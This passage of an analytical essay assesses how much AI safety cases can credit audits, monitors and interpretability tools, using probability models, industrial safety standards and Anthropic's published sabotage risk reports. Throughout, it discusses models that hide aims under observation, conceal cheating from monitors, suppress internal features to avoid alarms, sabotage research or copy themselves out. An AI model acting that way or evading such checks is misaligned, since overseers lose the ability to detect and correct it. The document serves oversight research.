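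The essay ranks ten levels of difficulty by which methods would be enough. At levels 1 to 3, ordinary training works, perhaps with human or AI feedback. Levels 4 and 5 require AI systems that help people with oversight and research. Interpretability first becomes necessary at level 6, where a model can behave perfectly under observation while hiding other aims. At higher levels, models also defeat interpretability tools, and the hardest levels require a new kind of AI or have no solution.

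Suppose someone sees a 30% chance that the true difficulty is at levels 1 to 3, a 20% chance that it is at level 4 or 5, a 15% chance that it is at level 6 and a 35% chance that it is higher. If developers had mastered everything up to level 5, their chance of success would be 50%. Mastering interpretability (level 6) as well would raise it to 65%. There is an 85% chance that this would make no difference, because developers would either succeed without it (50%) or fail even with it (35%). But nobody could tell beforehand which level was the true one, so the 15-point gain would be worth having.

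The essay tentatively places big jumps in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. The order of the levels is also uncertain, because interpretability might be easier to develop than other forms of oversight.

#### A simple model of unknown difficulty

In a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt models thresholds mathematically for research problems in general. He assumes that solving a problem takes a fixed amount of work, D, and that anything less achieves nothing. If D were known, the chance of success would jump from 0 to 1 when the work reached D. When D is unknown, the chance that a given amount of work is enough is the chance that D is no larger than that amount, which rises gradually as the work increases.

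When people can't say even roughly how large D is, he suggests spreading the probability evenly over its logarithm, between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. The chance of success after z units of work is then:

chance of success = log(z / x) / log(y / x)

Each doubling of the work adds the same amount to the chance of success, wherever it starts within the range. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) puts the effort behind the Moon landings at about 3.5 million person-years, and the effort spent so far on P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, at 3,000 to 6,000. If the work needed to make AI safe could be anything from 3,500 to 3.5 million person-years, each doubling adds about 10 percentage points. If the upper limit were a million times the lower limit, instead of a thousand, each doubling would add about 5.

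The forum post *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) uses the same model to warn that people who have a single best guess of the difficulty, and think that some extra work would be enough, will overestimate the value of that work. Increasing the work from z₀ to z₁ raises the chance of success by log(z₁ / z₀) / log(y / x), so the wider the uncertainty, the less likely any particular contribution is to be decisive. In a comment, Cotton-Barratt replies that a single guess can also make people too pessimistic, because those who expect even the extra work to fail overlook the chance that the problem is easier than they think.

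#### The same model for hit rates

The model also applies to detection tools. Suppose safety requires a minimum hit rate that the developer does not know. The table shows how much each of two improvements raises the chance of meeting that minimum. Each improvement removes a fifth of the misses.

| What the developer believes about the required hit rate | From 50% to 60% | From 99% to 99.2% |
|---|---|---|
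| It is exactly 99.9% | 0 points | 0 points |
| It could be anything from 50% to 100%, with equal probability | 20 points | 0.4 points |
| It is 99.9% with 90% probability, and otherwise as in the row above | 2 points | 0.04 points |
| The tolerable miss rate lies between 50% and 0.1%, spread evenly over its logarithm | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |

Someone who is 90% sure that only extreme reliability is enough should still expect the ten-point gain to add two points to the chance of success. The gain is negligible only for someone who is almost certain of the threshold, and the reasons for believing in it do not justify that much confidence.

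The table also shows that the value of an improvement depends heavily on the kind of uncertainty about the threshold. Moving from 99% to 99.2% is worth almost nothing if the required hit rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%. The same move is worth as much as the ten-point gain if the developer doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the miss rate it can tolerate. Saying that the threshold is unknown doesn't settle which case applies.

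### S-shaped success curves

Many discussions of AI risk assume a particular slope, an S-shaped or logistic curve. The chance of success stays close to zero when the effort is far too small, rises steeply in the middle and flattens out near 100%. This shape is easiest to handle with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

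If progress adds steadily to the log-odds of success, the probability of success follows an S-shaped curve. This happens, for example, when research must reach a certain quality to succeed, extra work raises the average quality, and luck varies the quality around that average according to a logistic distribution. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.65, but how much the probability changes depends on where it started.

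| Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Gain in percentage points | Share of the risk of failure removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | 24% |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 | 39% |

The same advance is worth about nineteen times as much to someone who starts at 50% as to someone who starts at 1%. Yudkowsky applies this idea in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about a start-up that has neglected computer security. A consultant puts the odds against the project at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might make success five times as likely, but the odds against it would still be 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. She says that looking for improvements makes more sense for a project with a 15% chance of success. Multiplying that project's odds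 by five would raise its chance to about 47%.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates that the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is above 10% even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. He thinks the first human-level systems might be fairly easy to align, and that simple measures might work, such as training some AI systems to expose dangers in others. Those systems could then help with harder problems later. He adds that successful projects often look messy from close up, so visible incompetence is weak evidence that a project will fail. If the outcome could easily go either way, extra effort is unusually valuable.

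Karnofsky calls his picture vague and considers three objections to it: AI systems might become far more capable than their supervisors very quickly, even human-level systems might be bound to develop dangerous ambitions, and a few dangerous systems might be able to do catastrophic damage even if safe ones outnumber them. He finds each objection plausible but less than 50% likely, though the chance that at least one is right could be much higher. If each independently had a 40% chance of being right, there would be only a 22% chance that all three were wrong. That is still well above the bottom of the curve.

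#### Objections to assuming an S-shape

Nobody has measured how the chance of solving a problem rises with effort, so the shape of that curve is an assumption. In Cotton-Barratt's model, each doubling of effort within the range of plausible difficulty helps as much as the last, so the curve has no flat section at the bottom of that range. He does not think his curve is exactly right. If part of a problem is routine work of a known size, effort achieves nothing until that part is done. If there is a slow but certain method, the chance of success jumps when there is enough effort to complete it.

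The curve could also have several steep parts with flat stretches between them. For example, someone might think that AI safety is probably either fairly easy or almost impossible. On that view, once developers have done enough for the easy case, more work adds very little for a long time, even though the chance of success is far from both 0% and 100%.

When people say an outcome could go either way, extra effort is unusually valuable only if the outcome is finely balanced. It is worth much less if the outcome is already nearly settled and people just don't know which way. Suppose someone thinks the true chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, which makes the overall chance 50%. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a 1% chance by 0.6 percentage points and a 99% chance by 0.4, so the average gain is only about 0.5 points. The same addition would raise a true 50% chance by 12.2 points,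 because the curve relating log-odds to probability is steepest there.

An S-shaped curve can reverse who should care most about a tool. In the calculation based on Cappelen and colleagues' four layers of safety, better oversight cut everyone's estimate of the risk by a fifth, so pessimists' estimates fell by the most percentage points. On an S-shaped curve, a strong pessimist's estimate barely falls. The two calculations reflect different reasons for pessimism. A tool that catches a fifth of the remaining cases is extremely valuable if disaster is likely because there is little else to stop it. But if disaster is likely because the systems will be too capable for any available tool, a slightly better tool will fail too.

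Log-odds remain useful for comparing views. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% and one who puts it at 20% might agree that a discovery doubles the odds of avoiding it, which would lower their estimates to about 98% and 11%. But maximizing average log-odds can lead to the wrong choice. For example, one plan might give humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, while another is equally likely to give it a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The second plan is better because its overall chance of survival is 0.55%, but its average log-odds are lower.

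Many problems can be partly solved, and a partial solution may still prevent some disasters. Cotton-Barratt points out that extra work often makes a solution arrive sooner rather than determining whether anyone ever finds it. This speedup is worth little only if the solution has to arrive by a deadline and still misses it. In a later post, Cotton-Barratt extends his logarithmic rule to fields made up of many separate problems. Detection may be more like such a field than like a single theorem, since a tool that finds one kind of hidden behaviour is useful even if it misses others.

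Finally, some improvements may reduce safety. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* warns that methods too weak for the real difficulty can make a model look safe, and make it more useful and easier to sell, while its dangerous aims remain. For example, if an improved audit still misses the most capable deceivers, its clean result could persuade a developer to release one.

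## What a safety case can credit to an improved tool

When a developer cites a clean audit as a reason to release a model, its safety case has to state how much the audit proves. The risk reduction that a safety case can credit to a tool may be much smaller than the actual reduction.

### Where a detection tool enters the argument

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) study a published template that splits this claim in two. The first part is that the system would not make conventional cyberattacks more dangerous, and the second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The developer keeps dividing each claim until evidence can support the resulting claims directly.

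A safety case needs an argument that connects its evidence to its claims. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize the template for supporting its claim about new kinds of attack with evidence alone. The same kind of argument is needed for detection tools, to show why "the audit caught 34 of 56 test models" supports the claim that "the audit would catch 60% of dangerous models like ours."

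In the invented example, suppose the developer wants to claim that its policy of releasing models that pass the audit carries less than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per audited model. It needs at least these sub-claims:

- At most 5% of such models are dangerous.
- The audit catches at least a stated share of the dangerous ones.
- The developer holds back every model that the audit flags.
- A dangerous model that the audit misses has at most a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.
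- Other routes to catastrophe add almost nothing.

A better tool strengthens only the claim about the audit's hit rate. Without an audit the risk is 0.5%, so the audit has to cut it fivefold, which takes a hit rate of 80%. The usual measure is the risk-reduction factor, the risk without a safeguard divided by the risk with it. For an audit whose flags the developer always obeys, this is 1 / (1 − h), where h is the hit rate. The new tool raises it from 2 to 2.5. (The factor per released model is lower, at about 1.8 with the old audit and 2.2 with the new one, because the audit also holds back some safe models.)

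The importance of a tool's hit rate depends on the argument a safety case makes. Shah and colleagues think that for current models a developer can argue inability, meaning that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. A detection tool adds little to that argument. Once models are more capable, a developer can argue control, meaning that its safeguards would catch and stop a harmful act. That argument depends heavily on a monitor's hit rate, which a team measures by playing the part of a misaligned model and trying to get past the safeguards. An audit for hidden aims supports a third argument, that the model is unlikely to be misaligned at all, which Shah and colleagues consider more speculative. They say that reliable methods for measuring misalignment do not yet exist, and that a model may misbehave only in rare situations that testers never try.

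*Safety Cases* (2024) also covers arguments that a model is not just pretending to be aligned. Some would need advances in interpretability that are likely to take years. The paper rates their maximum strength as only "moderate", because the developer has to list the possible threats and answer each one, and can't easily tell whether the list is complete.

For misuse by people, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes a model that uses estimates of the safeguards' performance to calculate how much they reduce overall risk. The argument is hard to make when a few successful requests are enough to cause serious harm, when there are too many routes to harm for any test set to represent them all, or when the harm happens faster than the developer can respond.

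### Reducing risk without being able to show it

Shah and colleagues point out that "not all risk-reducing actions are easily justified" in a safety case. Their example is myopic optimisation, which trains a model to care only about the near-term results of its actions. This removes an incentive to cheat in ways an overseer wouldn't notice. But it helps most when the overseer would notice nothing, so the developer has trouble collecting evidence that it has helped.

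Interpretability tools have the same problem. They would be most valuable against a model whose deception no other method could expose, and researchers have no confirmed examples of such models to test them on. Researchers can test them on models with implanted behaviours, but then the safety case also has to argue that the results carry over.

Some tools reveal much less than they seemed to. Saliency maps, for example, are pictures meant to highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer. Shah and colleagues recount that when researchers replaced the weights in some of a model's layers with random numbers, some kinds of saliency map looked much the same. A map that hardly changes when those layers lose what they had learned is not good evidence about what they had learned. The test was simple, and any developer that wants credit for an interpretability tool should be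 able to report a similar one.

### The tenfold rule in industry

Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis to decide how much credit to give a safeguard such as an alarm or a valve. They estimate how often a fault will occur and multiply this by the chance that each safeguard fails. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces an example from a draft of IEC 61511, an international standard for the process industries. In the example, a reactor loses its cooling water about once in ten years. Four precautions each cut the risk of a fire tenfold and a relief valve cuts it a hundredfold, so this fault should lead to a fire about once in ten million years.

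Under the draft, a safeguard counts as an independent layer in this calculation only if it cuts the risk at least tenfold and is available at least 90% of the time. It must also address one specific hazard, work independently of the other layers, be dependable and allow regular testing. Teaching slides from Purdue University give the same tenfold minimum.

Other rules treat 10 as a maximum. According to Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), IEC 61511 limits a plant to claiming a factor of less than 10 for its ordinary control system, including its operators' actions. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British report that followed the Buncefield depot explosion, allows a factor of at most 10 for an alarm delivered through such a system. The report counts the sensor, the signal, the operator and the means of stopping the leak as parts of one layer. If another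 layer shares any of these parts, the simplest approach is to claim nothing for the alarm.

The report is just as strict about people who check other people's work. A plant should claim no credit for a check unless it can explain why the checker would notice a mistake the first person missed. The first person may also take less care because someone else will check. A developer that claims credit for both a human reviewer and an AI assistant should have to address both problems.

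For safeguards that must work when called on, engineers use the safety integrity levels of a related standard, IEC 61508. The table lists the levels from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) and adds the hit rate that would give the same risk reduction as each level.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed | Risk-reduction factor | Equivalent hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
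| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 90% to 99% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 99% to 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 99.99% to 99.999% |

The audits in the example, with factors of 2 and 2.5, don't reach level 1. The draft of IEC 61511 assumes that a person under stress fails 50% to 100% of the time, so the old audit is about as good as the best case for a person under stress. To reach a factor of 10 by combining independent audits, a developer would need four with a 50% hit rate (2⁴ = 16) or three with a 60% hit rate (2.5³ = 15.6). The improvement would save the developer one audit, provided the developer could show that the audits were independent.

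Even an audit with a 90% hit rate would not be equivalent to a level 1 safeguard. The calculations behind these levels concern random hardware failures, whereas a model might deliberately try to evade the audit.

The credit also depends on how realistically engineers account for the limits of their tests. The 61508 Association works through the example of a system that shuts valves when pressure gets too high. The first estimate of its risk-reduction factor is 777. With the same equipment, assuming that more of the sensors' failures have a shared cause lowers the estimate to 717, and allowing for faults that the yearly tests can't reveal lowers it to 295.

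### How many test models a claim needs

To show that the new audit, with a 60% hit rate, is better than the old one, with a 50% hit rate, researchers need about 390 test models for each audit. This assumes the usual standards of a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Running both audits on the same models can greatly reduce the number needed. If the new audit catches everything the old one does, as in the example, about 80 models are enough. If the two audits' successes are unrelated, researchers still need about 390 models and have to run both audits on each one.

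A safety case also needs a hit rate that the audit is very likely to reach, which is lower than the rate it achieved in tests. The next table assumes the audit catches exactly 60% of the test models. It gives the lowest hit rate consistent with this result at 95% confidence, and the factor the developer could claim based on that rate.

| Independent test models | Caught | Lowest plausible hit rate | Factor the developer can claim |
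|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 47% | 1.90 |
| 100 | 60 | 51% | 2.05 |
| 400 | 240 | 56% | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 57% | 2.35 |

With 50 test models, the developer couldn't claim even the factor of 2 that the old audit provides. AuditBench, the largest auditing experiment described earlier, has 56 test models.

A perfect score would support a much stronger claim. The earlier calculation for confirming a low false-alarm rate also works for misses. If a tool caught all of 56 independent dangerous models, the developer could say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most 5.2%, and so claim a factor of about 19. Showing a miss rate of at most 1% again takes 299 models with no misses, or 473 with one miss.

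#### Related models count for less

These figures assume that each test model gives independent evidence, but AuditBench's 56 models don't. They share 14 hidden behaviours, with four versions of each, and a tool that finds a behaviour in one version is more likely to find it in the others. The earlier formula for the effective votes of a panel of judges applies to each group of four. With a correlation of 0.5, four versions count as 1.6 independent models and all 56 count as about 22, so a perfect score would show only that the miss rate is below roughly 13%. If the four versions always gave the same result, the 56 models would count as 14 and the limit would be 19%.

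Researchers also made all 56 from one Llama model. If a tool's success depends mainly on the underlying model, a developer with a different model has evidence from a single case, however many versions the researchers tested. Adding a fifth version of each behaviour would not change this. Testing a few behaviours in models from several developers would be more useful, though the total might be less impressive.

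### Clean tests of a task with several steps

Many dangerous tasks have several steps, and developers often test each step separately. They start an AI agent at each milestone and count how often it reaches the next one. In October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues worked out what such tests can prove if the agent fails every time. The same reasoning applies to a monitor that blocks every attempt at every step.

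The earlier limits of 169 and 10 attempts come from a test of Google's Gemini 1.0 models, with ten failures at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, those 40 failures can't rule out an 8.8% chance of success at each milestone, which would give the agent about a 1 in 16,600 chance of passing all four in a row. The agent must do this to finish if each failure sends it back to the beginning. A run of four successes can start at only B − 3 places in B attempts, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3) / 16,600. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is only 10, because the four successes can fall anywhere among the attempts.

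The number of tests a developer needs depends on whether failures erase the agent's progress, and the difference grows quickly with the number of attempts. Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finishing a four-step task in a million attempts. The developer needs about 1,200 clean tests if every failure erases the agent's progress and about 16 million if none does. Wiping the agent's workspace after each blocked attempt would reduce the risk and make it far easier to show that the risk is low.

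The result depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that at every point in real use, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of success is no higher than in the tests. The tests can't check this assumption, and it would be false if the agent learned from its failures or if the starting points the testers prepared were harder than the ones it reached by itself. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone, but it could find a route that does. Earlier research they cite found that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

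This method is useful for safeguards that are already very reliable, because it relies on a record without misses. An audit with a 60% hit rate will soon miss something, so it gains nothing from the method.

### Confidence in the whole argument

A safety case can contain two kinds of probability. One is part of the claim, as in "the chance of a catastrophe is below 0.1%". The other is the confidence that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to that of a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 19 times out of 20. A developer can often make a stronger claim with less confidence, or a weaker claim with more. In the table above, 240 catches out of 400 support 95% confidence that the hit rate is at least 56%, but only about 50% confidence that it is at least 60%.

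Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate the confidence in a small fragment of the cyber safety case, using a framework called Assurance 2.0. The fragment has seven parts, and the claim holds only if all seven do. One way to calculate overall confidence is to multiply the confidence in each part. A more cautious way, which doesn't rely on the parts being independent, is to add up the doubts and subtract the total from 100%. With either method, 95% confidence overall requires about 99.3% confidence in each part. If the developer were 90% confident in each part, overall confidence would be 48% by the first method and 30% by the second.

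Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach for judgements about the future, and a full safety case would have many more than seven parts. They also note that a different structure might do better, such as one where several arguments support the same claim. If an audit and a monitor each gave 90% confidence that a model was safe to release, and their weaknesses were unrelated, the combined confidence would be 99%. The earlier evidence on shared errors suggests the true figure would be lower.

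One proposal is to get the individual estimates from a panel of language models, using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and revise them after seeing each other's reasons. Other people could repeat the process and inspect the reasoning, which is harder with human experts. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and language models often make the same mistakes, so agreement within the panel might be weak evidence that the estimate is right.

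Their advice on dealing with doubts is easier to use. They recommend asking outsiders to look for flaws in the argument, then ranking the flaws by how likely they are to be real, how much damage they would do and how much work they would take to resolve. For the new audit, the concern that the developer's model may not resemble the test models would rank well above the concern that the hit rate may be 57% instead of 60%. Testing another thousand models of the same kind would address only the smaller concern, about the hit rate.

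The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues, who report his objection, share some of his worry and warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a formality that approves a decision already made. In their view, developers writing a proper safety case collect evidence about risk throughout a system's development. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made over many years, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. On that view, an audit at the end of training can't provide most of the argument for safety, whether it catches 50% of dangerous models or 90%.

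### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Running n tests can't show that a failure is much rarer than 1 in n. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an attempt to avoid this limit by calculating the chance of a catastrophic output without finding an input that produces one.

Suppose a model would suggest a catastrophic action only if 20 features of its internal activity were all strong at once. Researchers could measure how often each feature is strong. If each is strong 1% of the time and the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are strong at once is 10⁻⁴⁰, far too small to detect by testing. This estimate depends almost entirely on the independence assumption, because the chance could be as high as 1% if a single cause could activate all 20 features together.

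In one version of the method, researchers approximate the activity in the model's first layer with a bell-shaped distribution, calculate how each later layer would change it, and use the result to estimate the chance of catastrophe. In another, they describe the activity as a combination of separate features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. Both versions tend to fit the model's typical behaviour. A feature that represents lethality might be almost useless for describing ordinary conversations, so the method could leave it out even though it is the feature that matters for estimating the chance of catastrophe.

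If the method worked, it could help especially with deceptive models. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will presumably make a mistake occasionally, though perhaps too rarely for testers to see. The researchers would only need to notice that the model would deliberately cause a catastrophe under some conditions, and would not need an accurate estimate of how often it makes such mistakes.

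A safety case can't yet rely on any of this work. The Alignment Research Center is optimistic about it in the long run, but its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling, an older technique that tests the inputs most likely to cause trouble and then corrects for that selection. The approach also needs a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs, and nobody knows how to build one that is good enough.

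### Whether to credit only the worst case

A cautious regulator could credit a tool only with the lowest hit rate that fits the evidence, under the worst conditions the tool is likely to meet. With 50 test models, the regulator would then give the new audit no more credit than the old one, even before allowing for difficult conditions. That allowance could be large, since the best tool's gain in AuditBench almost disappeared on the hardest models.

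In 2018, several papers at a machine-learning conference presented defences against inputs designed to fool image classifiers. Shah and colleagues describe how, within months, other researchers completely defeated six of seven such defences and partly defeated the seventh. The original tests had used attacks that were too weak. A regulator that had credited the defences' published performance would have been badly wrong about nearly all of them.

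The obvious objection is that the rule excludes useful tools. Three independent audits that each cut the risk by a factor of 2.5 would together cut it nearly sixteenfold, but under a tenfold minimum the safety case could credit none of them. A developer that bought only tools it could credit would therefore buy none of the three. Even the fuel storage report acknowledges that some analysts may find its simplest approach "excessively conservative", because it ignores any safeguard that operates through a control system in which the original fault occurred.

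British safety law avoids part of this problem by separating the duty to use a safeguard from the credit a safety case can claim for it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells its inspectors that a company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. There is no fixed formula, but one rule of thumb sets the limit at twice the benefit for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. In the units used for the earlier release decision, the new audit saves about 5 units per model for a developer that releases every model that passes. With a ratio of ten, the developer would have to adopt the audit unless it cost more than about 50 units per model, even if it earned no credit in the safety case.

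A developer can also claim credit for a group of tools as a whole. The fuel storage report allows partial credit for safeguards that share components if the analyst carefully models how they would fail. For AI, researchers could run all the safeguards on the same dangerous cases and calculate a lower bound for the whole set. The developer might then be able to claim most of the three audits' sixteenfold reduction, and the result would already account for any errors the audits share.

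Lower bounds are a poor guide to which tool to use. Suppose one tool catches 30 of 50 test models and another catches 550 of 1,000. The lower bound is 47% for the first tool and 52% for the second, but there is roughly a 75% chance that the first is better. A developer should normally choose by the best estimate and then test the first tool more thoroughly.

The cautious rule seems right for a claim that a potentially dangerous release is safe, because a mistake could be irreversible and the developer has a stake in the answer. But how cautious the rule is depends on the list of conditions behind it. The statistical bound accounts only for bad luck in choosing the test models, so someone still has to imagine how a real dangerous model might differ from all of them. If they leave out the difference that matters, the true hit rate could be far below the "worst case" in the safety case.

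## How published safety cases and risk reports have used detection evidence

Developers' published documents so far mostly describe the value of their detection tools in words, without risk-reduction factors. The earliest were sketches of arguments about future models. In 2024 the British government's AI safety institute, AISI, wrote that such an argument could use interpretability either only to detect misalignment or also to remove it. A developer that used it only for detection would need separate evidence that the detector was accurate, perhaps from a team that had tried to fool it.

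### Two early sketches

One of the sketches in Roger Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), written for Anthropic, relies on monitoring a model's internal features. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models more capable than those of the time. In the sketch, researchers identify the features that would be most concerning if active, such as those involved in planning sabotage, and an alarm goes off whenever one activates. To check the method, one team builds models that misbehave in a specific situation, and another team tries to catch them.

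One objection is that these features should almost never activate in a well-behaved model, which makes them hard to find. A sparse autoencoder learns features from examples, and it would see very few examples of a feature that is active in one passage out of a billion. Test models only partly solve this problem, because a model trained to commit sabotage may activate the feature often enough for researchers to find it, but a model whose aim stays dormant may not. The alarm's hit rate on test models could then be much higher than its hit rate on models with dormant aims.

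The sketch also assumes that a model could not work out how to keep its internal activity from triggering the alarm, which Grosse notes a real safety case would have to justify. One reader suggested asking a model to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping its internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge as weak as possible, and checking whether larger models do this better. Grosse does not present the argument as finished, and says that none of the three sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

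*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on oversight during training. A company trains an AI research agent through debate, so that it learns to be honest and does not sabotage the company's research. The argument has four claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game means that the agent is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest while it is in use.
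4. The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

The judge's error rate matters most for the second claim, because winning debates is evidence of honesty only if the judge usually rewards the honest side. It also matters for the third, because the company keeps training the agent during use. The first claim could be true even with a terrible judge, because an agent can become very good at persuading one who is easily fooled. The fourth doesn't depend on the judge, but it determines how low the error rate has to be. In the experiments with human judges described earlier, accuracy after a debate was 57.6%, which would give the second claim little support. An average error rate may also be too optimistic, because an agent in training can learn which false arguments the judge reliably accepts, much as some models learned which lies a detector missed.

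### Anthropic's pilot report

The *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025), Anthropic's first complete assessment of this kind, covers the risk that Claude Opus 4 would take harmful actions of its own accord that contributed to a later catastrophe. It concludes that this risk is "very low, but not completely negligible". Interpretability played no significant part in the assessment. Anthropic relied on the model's limited abilities, its similarity to earlier models, monitoring, and an audit that included more than a dozen kinds of behavioural test and hundreds of hours of conversation with human testers.

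The report goes through nine pathways to catastrophe and rates how much reassurance each kind of evidence provides. The table shows four of the ratings for monitoring.

| Pathway | Harmful actions needed | Difficulty of the actions | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing poor work throughout safety research | Many | Low | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Few | High | Moderate |
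| Leaking the company's secrets | Few | Low | Weak |
| Copying itself out of the company and operating alone | Few | High | Strong |

Anthropic thinks that catching even a low percentage of attempts to sabotage experiments would probably be enough, because a few clear catches would lead it to restrict the model and most of the damage could be undone. This is the case described earlier, in which one catch ends the threat. A monitor with an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt would catch at least one of ten attempts 89% of the time. But according to the report, this pathway needs only a few harmful actions. With three attempts, the same monitor would catch at least one 49% of the time, and a monitor with a 30% chance per attempt would do so 66% of the time. A better monitor would therefore help more here than Anthropic's reasoning suggests, unless the model needed many tries to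 succeed.

A model may do damage the first time it leaks information. Anthropic tested for leaks with 11 invented scenarios in which the model finds evidence of serious wrongdoing at an AI company. It ran each scenario ten times, and the model leaked nothing. If all 110 runs were independent, we could be 95% confident that the model leaks in less than 2.7% of such situations. If the ten runs of a scenario always gave the same result, that limit would rise to 24%. Anthropic doesn't claim either figure, and says its methods are far from ruling out rare behaviour that needs only a single conversation.

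Anthropic gave no probability of catastrophe, but it guessed that monitoring its experimental agents could cut the risk by up to half. It also guessed that monitoring most internal use, with the ability to interrupt the model, could cut the risk more than tenfold. For a cut that large, the newly monitored use would have to account for over 90% of the risk, and the monitor would have to prevent over 90% of that. Anthropic expected even a monitor built on a much weaker model to catch most of the failures Anthropic had considered, so the gain would come from monitoring more of the model's activity, and a more accurate monitor would add little.

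### What the pilot's reviewers doubted

An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot and accepted its conclusion. METR was more sceptical about the detection evidence in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had taken some confidence from two exercises in which its auditing methods caught the hidden behaviour of a test model. METR was not surprised by this, since the behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. It thought the exercises provided little evidence about how well the methods would detect rarer or subtler kinds of misalignment.

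METR also doubted how much Anthropic could learn from the model's written reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a model with a hidden aim would almost certainly reveal it there at some point. METR replied that a model could learn not to mention such an aim, particularly if its training had penalised it for doing so. Anthropic first told METR that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, which weakened the written reasoning as evidence. Anthropic then revised the report.

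A third disagreement was about how to tell whether the model was learning to hide its cheating. During training, Anthropic had counted how often its monitors flagged the model for cheating on programming tasks, once using only the model's reasoning and comments and once using everything it wrote. Anthropic expected the first count to fall faster than the second if the model was learning to hide its cheating. The two fell together, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was not hiding it. METR thought it was unclear how the counts would change in a model that was learning to hide. Nobody had measured the hit rate of this comparison, which would require testing it on a model that had learned to hide its cheating.

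METR asked Anthropic to make clear which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. This request is close to asking for the value of each piece of information, but a developer can answer it without estimating probabilities.

### Why three separate arguments did not work

Anthropic had first planned a different structure, built on three largely independent arguments that would rarely all fail together. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman (2025) lists the arguments he and his coauthors on the pilot had hoped to make: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that the company would notice and intervene if it tried.

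None of the three arguments was strong enough on its own. Current models can already carry out simple but harmful sabotage if no one monitors them. Bowman is fairly convinced that they have no lasting malign intentions, but he can't rule out that some unusual context will occasionally make a model behave very differently. Neither Anthropic nor its competitors had all the monitoring and response systems that the third argument required.

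The arguments were also not independent. In the pilot report, Anthropic trusts its audit and its monitors partly because the model is not capable enough to deceive them, so a more capable model would weaken all three arguments at once. The same audit would also catch a smaller share of dangerous models if those models were more capable, so a developer could improve its tools every year and still see its detection rate fall.

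The authors ended up defending a few dozen smaller claims and combining them separately for each pathway. This took about six months, most of it spent finding out who or what would notice a given kind of behaviour and how quickly anyone would respond. Bowman says the work also showed where an interpretability method that had not been a priority could make the argument much stronger.

### The 2026 reports

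White-box tools had a larger role in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks investigating the model. Anthropic also used steering to suppress internal activity that might lead the model to think it was being tested, and ran most of its important tests with and without this steering. This precaution was sensible because signs of a test had a moderate effect on the model's behaviour.

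Anthropic thinks the interpretability investigation would probably have caught a misaligned aim that was active in many contexts, but does not think it would have caught one active only in contexts the researchers had not studied. Suppose that, in the invented example, two fifths of the dangerous 5% of models have the first kind of aim and three fifths have the second. An investigation that caught 60% of the first group and none of the second would have an overall hit rate of 24%.

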